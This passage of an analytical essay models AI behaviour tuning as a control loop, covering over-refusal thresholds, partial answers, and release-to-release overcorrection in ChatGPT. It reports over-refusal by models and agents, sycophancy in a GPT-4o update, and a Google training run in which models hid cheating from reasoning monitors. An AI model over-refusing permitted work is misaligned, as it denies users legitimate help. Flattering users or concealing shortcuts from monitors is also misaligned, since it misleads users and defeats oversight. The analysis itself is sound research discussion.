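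Preference training may not have caused the change. The Claude models cited safety policy in 99.8% of their refusals. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals followed a few standard templates, possibly from a filter outside the model. Retraining the model would do little to reduce over-refusal caused by such a filter.

Agents, which take actions as well as writing answers, seem to err heavily on the side of caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents proceed and hold back when they should. Models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Treated as one model, they have a separation of about 2.9, so moving the threshold to cut the first error to 5% would raise the second to about 10%. This estimate is only a rough guide because the figures pool many models and the benchmark's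 cases are meant to be difficult.

### Choosing the threshold

Even with a known separation, the developer still has to choose a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest basing it on the relative costs of the two errors. If a fraction p of requests is harmful, answering one of them costs C_miss, and refusing a benign request costs C_false, the total expected cost is lowest at

$$t^{*} = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}}{p\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

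Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that answering one is 100 times as bad as refusing a benign request. With a separation of 2, the best threshold is almost exactly 1, so a 16% rate of false refusals is the right target for this model. If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold drops to about −0.16, and the model should refuse 56% of benign requests. If it is 100 times as bad but only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the threshold rises to 2.15, and the model should refuse 1.6% of benign requests and answer more than half of the harmful ones.

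Nobody knows these costs to within a factor of ten, and p changes with who uses the product. A thermostat's owner can choose 70°F because it feels comfortable, but a developer can't tell from users' experience whether 16% is the right rate of false refusals. Users can complain about a false refusal, while people harmed by an answer may never learn where it came from.

### One model, two readings

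A refusal rate also depends on which requests the developer tests. XSTest, the first benchmark made for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that look alarming on the surface. The later OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. In its comparison of 32 models, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more benign ones. The threshold model predicts this pattern if language models differ mainly in their thresholds.

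Current models do well on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six production models on nearly 6,000 benign prompts from such benchmarks and found the classic sets close to saturated. A developer who relied on them might conclude that over-refusal was almost solved.

Results from newer benchmarks conflict with that, and with one another. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. Most models, including GPT-5.5, answered more than 98% of the prompts they should answer. Yet in the same month, GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign protein-design requests. Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of the requests in *RefusalBench*, at every level of risk, but less than 30% of the dangerous prompts in *BioTIER*.

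Differences between the prompts probably explain part of this, since the benign protein requests ask for detailed protocols, whereas many of the safe biology prompts ask about concepts. Filters at the service hosting a model could explain some of the rest. A target of "at most 5% false refusals" is usable only once the developer says which requests it covers and through which service the model receives them.

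### Partial answers

A model can also give a partial answer. For example, it might explain how a toxin affects the body without explaining how to make it. Some developers now train models to do this instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI has done so since GPT-5 and calls this approach "safe completions".

Allowing partial answers adds a second threshold to the threshold model. Suppose a model with a separation of 2 fully answers requests that score below 0, partially answers those between 0 and 2, and refuses those above 2. It then refuses 2.3% of benign requests, compared with 50% for a model that refuses everything above 0. Both models fully answer the same 2.3% of harmful requests.

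The separation is still 2, and about half of benign users get less than they asked for, but the consequences of a mistake change. If a partial answer is worth 80% of a full one to a benign user and 5% to a malicious one, benign users get 88% of the possible value instead of 50%, and malicious users get 4.7% instead of 2.3%. If partial answers leaked half of the dangerous content, malicious users would get 26%. So this kind of training can reduce over-refusal without better discrimination if the partial answers are safe.

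Some evidence suggests that the dangerous part of a request can often be separated from its topic. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. When these were rewritten as requests for explanations of the same topics, models complied every time with 263 of them.

Models may not give the explanation unless prompted. In tests with questions about eating disorders, *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) classified 64.3% of responses as total refusals and only 0.24% as partial refusals. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, system prompts that asked for safe help raised the share of responses providing it from 2.8% to 6.8%. Partial answers were far more common in *RefusalBench*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them to 64% of the dual-use requests and flatly refused 6%.

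Weidener and colleagues found that, across the nine models that often gave partial answers to dual-use requests, only about a third of those answers showed any concern about safety. Some of the others may have been incomplete for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a lack of knowledge.

The measurement also depends on how partial answers are counted. When a model declines a dangerous request and offers a harmless alternative, Marshall and colleagues count a refusal, because the user didn't get what they asked for. Gupta and Tanwisuth count the same response as a non-refusal, and therefore as an error. If a developer replaced every refusal of a harmful request with a safe alternative, the first measure would stay the same and the second would drop sharply. A controller using the second measure would then push the model back toward flat refusals.

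### A measurement that training changes

Training can also corrupt a measurement that was good when the run began. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe such an accident at Google, in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also acted on its written reasoning. This is the text a model produces while working toward an answer, and it is useful for monitoring because a model's plan to cheat on a task often appears there.

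Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

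If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who tracked only the wording would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was only one small run, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

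Better control would not have prevented this. An integral controller would have been worse than none, because it holds the reading at its setpoint whether or not the reading still measures the behaviour. A thermostat does the same in a cold room if its heater warms the thermometer directly. Here, the controller would have eased the penalty as the wording improved, while the shortcuts became more common.

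The same could happen with flattery. If a developer penalises phrases such as "great question", the model may stop using them but still agree with users' mistakes. It is safer to measure the outcome, in this case whether the model corrects a false belief, and to keep at least one measure out of the reward. Google could detect the problem only because it had evidence from the solutions as well as the reasoning.

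### Is a behaviour a level at all?

The most serious objection to the control comparison is that good behaviour means responding appropriately to each situation, so there is no single setpoint for a controller to hold. A room at 70°F is about as comfortable one day as the next, but a warm tone that suits someone who is grieving is unhelpful in a code review.

An average refusal rate can match its target even when the model refuses the wrong requests. If verified researchers and anonymous users send equal numbers of dual-use biology questions, and the developer wants a model to answer all of the researchers and none of the others, the correct refusal rate is 50%. A model that refuses every researcher and answers everyone else also has a 50% refusal rate, as does one that refuses a random half of each group.

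Marshall and colleagues propose something close to this example, recommending that verified researchers have access to dual-use material that models refuse to give the general public. The formula for the best threshold supports this, since a group with fewer malicious users should face a higher threshold.

Models' behaviour varies with context in ways that a single rate hides. For harmless human proteins, the Claude models in *RefusalBench* refused 10% of requests about predicting a structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme. DeepSeek R1 tended to refuse different requests. Some of this variation is not sensible. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a blank image can change how readily a model refuses.

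One answer is to set a separate target for each context, though no list of contexts will ever be complete. A control system can have any number of setpoints, but each needs its own measurement and a way to adjust it independently. A single penalty on refusals would move the refusal rates for researchers and the public together.

An average can be useful without defining good behaviour. If a developer gives a model the same prompts every month, a large shift in the average shows that something has changed. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models this way in May 2026 and again on 2 July. The table shows how many of the dangerous biology prompts each model refused.

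| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Each model answered every prompt ten times, so the three large changes are far beyond sampling error. They were spread broadly across topics and mostly went in one direction within each model, so little of the change cancelled out in the average.

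Refusal also behaves more like a level than the objection suggests. Cautious models tended to refuse nearly everything that less cautious ones refused, plus more. Across all 52 models, one dimension, roughly the overall tendency to refuse, accounted for 61% of the variation. A second, related to whether models also refused conceptual questions, accounted for 10%. The 61% figure is partly a result of testing models as different as DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused 6% of the dangerous prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 96%. Checkpoints from one training run would differ much less, and a single number might describe them less well.

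Fixed prompts can detect drift but don't explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points on dangerous prompts and changed by no more than about 2 points on safe ones. This looks like better separation of the two, but it may have had nothing to do with training, because the share of refusals that came from a filter in Google's interface rose from zero to almost 100%. Fixed prompts also miss behaviour they don't test, such as a habit that training rewards in one setting and that spreads to another.

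Drift measurements can supply a limited setpoint. The developer picks a release that people were content with, records how often it shows the behaviour on each group of prompts, and tries to keep later versions within a few points of those rates. This avoids deciding on an ideal rate, but it also preserves whatever was wrong with the chosen release. In *BioTIER*, most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous topic, and a developer who held such a model's rates steady would have kept it answering them.

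## Corrections across training rounds and model releases

In the release loop, a developer compares each new version with a chosen release and changes the training when they differ. This loop has a setpoint and can push a behaviour in either direction. It also has a delay, because the developer often starts training the next version before learning how people respond to the current one. The loop can therefore meet all three conditions for underdamping, and simple arithmetic gives the largest correction it can tolerate.

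### Correcting the same error twice

Put warmth on a scale on which the first release scores 0 and the developer wants 1. If x(k) is the warmth of release k, and every new release removes a fraction g of the error, then

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + g\,\big(1 - x(k)\big)$$

This process is an integrator because each correction stays in the training recipe and later corrections add to it. With g = 0.8, successive releases score 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, so warmth approaches its target without overshooting.

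Now suppose the team has to settle the next recipe before it can measure the current release. It uses the measurement from one release earlier:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + g\,\big(1 - x(k-1)\big)$$

With the same gain, the releases score 0.8, 1.6, 1.76, 1.28, 0.67 and 0.45. The first correction is fine, but when the team plans the second, its latest measurement is still 0, so it adds another 0.8 to a model that needed only 0.2.

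To find the gains at which this happens, write e(k) for x(k) − 1. The equation becomes

$$e(k+1) = e(k) - g\,e(k-1)$$

Its solutions are built from powers zᵏ, and substituting zᵏ gives

$$z^2 - z + g = 0, \qquad z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4g}}{2}$$

When g is at most 1/4, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so warmth rises to the target without passing it. When g is above 1/4, the roots are complex and warmth oscillates. The product of the two roots is g, so each complex root has magnitude √g, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √g with each release. The swings therefore shrink when g is below 1, stay the same size at 1, and grow above it.

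| Gain g | Release 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 2.16 | 0.48 | −0.91 | −0.29 |

Without the delay, oscillation would begin only above g = 1 and instability above g = 2. With a delay of two releases, the limits fall to about 0.15 and 0.62. At g = 0.8, a full cycle of oscillation takes about 6.4 releases, or a little over a year if the company releases a model every two months.

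Measurement noise causes larger swings in a lightly damped loop. If every measurement contains a random error, the delayed loop keeps swinging by about 1.6 times the typical size of that error when g = 0.8, and by about 0.43 times when g = 0.25.

A team can avoid most of this overshoot and still make strong corrections. After each correction, it can make no new one in the next release while it waits for the measurement, which with g = 0.8 gives warmth of 0.8, 0.8, 0.96 and 0.96. Or it can subtract from the measured gap any corrections it has made but not yet measured, so that warmth approaches the target smoothly, as it would without the delay. This second method requires knowing how strongly the model responds. If corrections are twice as strong as the team assumes, warmth still rises to 1.6 and then 1.92. A better option is to measure a candidate model before release, which removes the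 delay for any behaviour the tests cover.

Under this model, the number of corrections also helps distinguish two causes of overshoot. A loop that overshoots only because of delay needs at least two corrections in the same direction to pass the target. If a single correction passes the target, the team made it too strong or the language model responded more than expected.

### Flattery in GPT-4o: a disturbance

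The best-known reversal is the rollback of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

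An invented example shows how small changes can combine. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.4 points less than a plain one, the KL coefficient is 0.2, and the reference model flatters in 10% of its responses. Training lowers the rate to 1.5%. A change that makes flattery score 0.2 points higher would raise the rate to 3.9%, an increase a team might overlook. Three such changes together would raise it to 23%.

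OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the update. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that the signal favours flattery.

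The correction was fast by comparison. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The rise in flattery was a disturbance, a side effect of OpenAI's change to the reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had wanted a more intuitive and effective personality and had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Neither account describes the update as a correction for too little flattery, so there is no reason to call the result overshoot.

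Restoring an old version also differs from the corrections in the model above because it returns the behaviour to a known level whatever the gain. It therefore cannot overshoot, but it discards the update's improvements. OpenAI did the same with o4-mini in June 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. After less than a week, it withdrew a version meant to improve response length because its existing automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

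### Goblins: self-reinforcement with a delay

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unusual verbal habit across several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the chatbot was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

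Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward used to train this personality scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problems.

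Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop: the reward favours playful responses, some of these contain the tic, and the model produces it more often. Developers then use the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

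A short equation separates the two sources of growth. Let m(k) be the rate of goblin mentions in model k, r the amount that the reward adds directly, and a the amount that each mention passes on to the next model through reused responses:

$$m(k+1) = a\,m(k) + r$$

If a is below 1, mentions level off at r/(1 − a). With r = 1 and a = 0.5, the rate goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. After the reward is removed, the rate halves with each new model. If a is above 1, mentions keep growing even without the reward, until the developer filters the data.

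The published figures don't show which case applied. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. They were more frequent in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 never had that personality. This could mean that a was above 1, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward itself may still have been contributing.

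The delay prolonged the problem, but this was not overshoot either, because nobody had set a target rate of goblin mentions and the reward only pushed the rate up. Lower gain would have slowed the spread without stopping it. OpenAI instead removed the reward signal, filtered creature words out of the training data, and instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid them in the coding tool Codex.

The case also complicates the idea of separate targets for separate contexts, because a reward applied in one context can change behaviour in all the others.

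### Names: the closest case to overshoot

In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT addressed them by name at the start of nearly every response. After the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, others complained that it never used their names. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel said the company had asked "the previous model" to use names less often and had "overcorrected" (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*). In December, OpenAI began rolling out a fix to restore natural use of names.

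Here a company judged a behaviour excessive, reduced it below the level it wanted, and then began to increase it again. This is overshoot in the ordinary control-theory sense, although "natural" use is a vague setpoint. According to the public account, a single correction passed the target, so the overshoot more likely came from too large a correction, or from a model that responded more than expected, than from delay.

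The size of the overshoot is unknown. Keverenge describes one user whom ChatGPT had not addressed by name in six conversations. Six in a row without a name would happen less than 2% of the time if the chatbot used names in half of all conversations, but 53% of the time if it used them in 10%. So the report is good evidence that the September habit had gone, but six conversations are too few to distinguish occasional use from none.

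Keverenge's article also leaves open whether OpenAI made the change through instructions or training. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid their names unless they asked, but chatbots' reports about their own instructions are unreliable. The difference matters for control because an instruction is usually a weak correction with a short delay, while retraining is a stronger one with a long delay. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect behaviour less than post-training does.

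Using both an instruction and training can also correct the same error twice. Suppose an instruction immediately removes 60% of an error, while the team trains the next model on data from before the instruction, aiming to remove 80%. If the instruction stays in place when that model launches, the combined correction is about 140%, and the behaviour passes its target by 40% of the original error.

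One reversal doesn't show that the loop is underdamped. The comparison will be more convincing if users again complain about too many names in 2027.

### Warmth after GPT-5

GPT-5 is a more ambiguous case. To make it less flattering than GPT-4o, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

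GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025. Eight days later, OpenAI made its default personality warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional", according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes*. The new version added remarks such as "Good question". Internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

OpenAI made the model less flattering and then warmer. Flattery did not overshoot, at least on OpenAI's tests, because it fell and stayed down. Warmth may have fallen too far as a side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models affirmed more false beliefs, and training against flattery could plausibly reduce warmth too. But the launch notes called GPT-5's default style "neutral", so the company may have wanted a fairly reserved model and changed its mind after the complaints.

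The result also depends on what counts as flattery rather than warmth. OpenAI defines sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and counts brief acknowledgements as warmth. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company's announcement didn't explain how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. A test that counted "Good question" as flattery might have shown an increase.

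OpenAI has adjusted ChatGPT's tone many times. The table draws on the company's release notes, its product announcements *GPT‑5.1* (2025) and *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and Axios' news report *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The last column is a rough classification that treats emoji and flattery as signs of warmth.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o uses more emoji | Warmer |
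| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o uses slightly fewer emoji | Cooler |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o update increases flattery | Warmer |
| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI reverts that update | Cooler |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 launches with less flattery | Cooler |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer by default | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes more conversational | Warmer |
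| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes more measured | Cooler |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 drops overbearing phrases | Cooler |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 uses fewer gratuitous emoji | Cooler |

The direction reverses at five of ten opportunities, the average for a series of coin tosses, so the reversals alone don't show oscillation. The notes don't give the size of each change, so nobody can check whether the swings shrink. The intervals between reversals range from a few days to about six months, with no regular cycle.

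The two changes to GPT-5.2, first a new system prompt and then an update to the model itself, came only 19 days apart. If OpenAI had begun preparing the second before it knew the effect of the first, the delayed model would apply. The changes may also have addressed different qualities, since a tone can be both conversational and measured.

In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant could seem "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. The model had also refused some questions it could safely answer. OpenAI added that it was working to keep ChatGPT's personality more consistent across updates. Consistency is a reasonable aim for a feedback loop with a delay, but it isn't clear how the company would measure it.

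All of these cases come from one company, so they don't show how often such reversals happen elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues repeated refusal tests on models from other developers and found large shifts, but they measured each model only twice, which is too few to reveal a reversal.

### Changed goals

A training loop that follows a moving target perfectly will reverse direction whenever the target does. For example, if a developer wants a warmth of 7 in spring, 4 in summer and 6 in autumn, the model should become colder and then warmer. Calling a reversal overshoot requires knowing that the developer still wanted the earlier level when the model passed it.

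OpenAI's goals changed during this period. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI decided to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. On 10 August 2025, five days before the release of the warmer version of GPT-5, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company did not want AI to reinforce the delusions of people in a fragile mental state, Futurism reports. In October, the company retrained GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on that update and reports that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%.

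The company also revised its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's release notes, the September 2025 revision expanded the guidance on default personality, and the October revision discouraged behaviour that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant. Both revisions came between the warmth updates of August and November. GPT-5.1 could therefore have been a correction toward a new idea of how warm the model should be, in which case the term "overshoot" would be misleading.

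Written goals help test this explanation, but the Model Spec states principles rather than target rates. If a developer recorded its target before each correction, for example "names in 20–30% of conversations", outsiders could later tell an overshoot from a new preference. The name case is stronger evidence than the warmth cases because OpenAI admitted it had gone too far by its own standard.

### Different users complaining

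People also disagree about the right amount of warmth, so complaints can change direction even when the target doesn't. Suppose users' preferred warmth is normally distributed around 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and people complain when the chatbot is more than 3 points from their preference. Then 6.7% of users would complain that a chatbot with a warmth of 5 is too warm, and another 6.7% that it is too cold. With the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had in spring 2025, that would be about 33 million people in each group.

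If the developer raises warmth to 6, complaints of too much warmth rise to 15.9%, and complaints of too little fall to 2.3%. A developer that listens only to the group that complains more will learn the direction of the error. But if it then makes a large correction, the other group will complain more, even though few people have changed their minds.

There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that users have become attached to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled against changes. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, a developer in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* objected that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses. The developer was preparing to build GPT-5 into a product, and probably wanted something different from the people who had found it cold.

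The complaints about names also came from partly different places. The September post that Keverenge links to is from a general ChatGPT forum. The later posts include some from a forum for complaints about ChatGPT and some from a forum for people who treat a chatbot as a romantic partner. Members of the romantic-partner forum may have liked the frequent use of names all along. Still, a change in who was complaining can't explain the whole reversal, because OpenAI confirmed that it had reduced the use of names.

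A developer can separate the two effects by asking a random sample of users, or the same group of users, before and after each change. It can also let each user choose a setpoint and correct it immediately, which removes much of the delay. In November 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that preferences for tone vary between people and between conversations, and a month later it added settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and the use of headers and lists. The default still matters because many people never change it.

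### A new model that responds more strongly

The same correction can also have a different effect on a new model. Suppose ChatGPT uses a name in 80% of its responses, and an instruction lowers the log-odds of doing so by 2, which cuts the rate to 35%. If the next model follows instructions twice as strongly, the log-odds fall by 4 and the same instruction cuts the rate to 7%, even though its wording might have been right for the old model.

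This would fit the timing of the name complaints. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) lists better instruction following among the new model's improvements. Users began to complain about missing names after its release, and Bleuel mentioned a request made to the previous model. If the earlier model had used names about as often as OpenAI wanted, GPT-6.2 disturbed a loop that had already settled, and the "overcorrection" happened without anyone making a new correction.

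If the change was an instruction, OpenAI could look for the cause by running both models with and without it. If the older model uses names moderately with the instruction and GPT-6.2 hardly uses them, the main cause is how GPT-6.2 responds to the instruction. If both hardly use them, the instruction was too strong from the start. If GPT-6.2 rarely uses names even without the instruction, its training is responsible.

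In the delayed loop, a more responsive model raises the gain. If a new model responded twice as strongly, a team that believed it was using g = 0.6 would be using g = 1.2, and its corrections would grow instead of settling. Reusing a correction on a new model without measuring its effect again is therefore risky.

### Repeated rounds under controlled conditions

An experiment can rule out all three explanations by keeping the goal, the raters and the starting model fixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (May 2025) did this over four rounds of preference training. In each round, the latest language model generated new responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared them. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then trained a 410-million-parameter language model against it. They repeated most configurations with eight random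 seeds.

The experiments varied three things. A new reward model could train on the latest comparisons only, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample of fixed size. The language model's training could use the newest reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones. The language model could start each round from the original supervised model, from the previous round's model, or from an interpolation between earlier copies.

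Repeating the training rounds reduced overoptimization, mostly by making the reward model more accurate. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the runs that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. The proxy and gold rewards also moved closer together, although some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

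Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the reward models' scores or weights did no better than using the newest reward model alone. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Continuing from the previous round's model was the worst option. These models overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward staying at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had become less varied, which limited how much later training could improve them, even with a better reward model. The linear release model omits this effect because it assumes that the next correction can always undo the last one.

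With the best settings, quality improved by smaller amounts each round and showed no sign of oscillation. This is expected of a feedback loop without delay, and the researchers avoided delay by collecting new comparisons from the latest model before every round. But they measured overall quality and set no target for any particular behaviour, so the result doesn't show that warmth or flattery would settle as smoothly.

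Pooling could also help prevent overcorrection of such a behaviour. Suppose the ideal warmth score is 5, and raters first compare responses that score from 1 to 4. They prefer the warmer ones, so the reward model learns that more warmth is better, and training raises warmth to 8. In the second round, raters see responses between 7 and 9 and prefer the cooler ones. A reward model trained only on these comparisons could learn that less warmth is always better, and push the next model's warmth down to 2.

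If a reward model learns from both sets of comparisons, its score could peak between 4 and 7, giving training an approximate setpoint. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the two sets would not determine where in that range the peak should be. A third set of comparisons from within the range would help locate it more than another thousand from either extreme.

Pooling takes more compute as the data grows, and it slows the loop's response to a change of goal. If a developer decides after four rounds of equal size that it wants a less warm chatbot, the fifth round's comparisons will be only a fifth of the data, and the first four sets will still reward the old level of warmth. The developer will need to relabel or remove the old comparisons that conflict with the new target.
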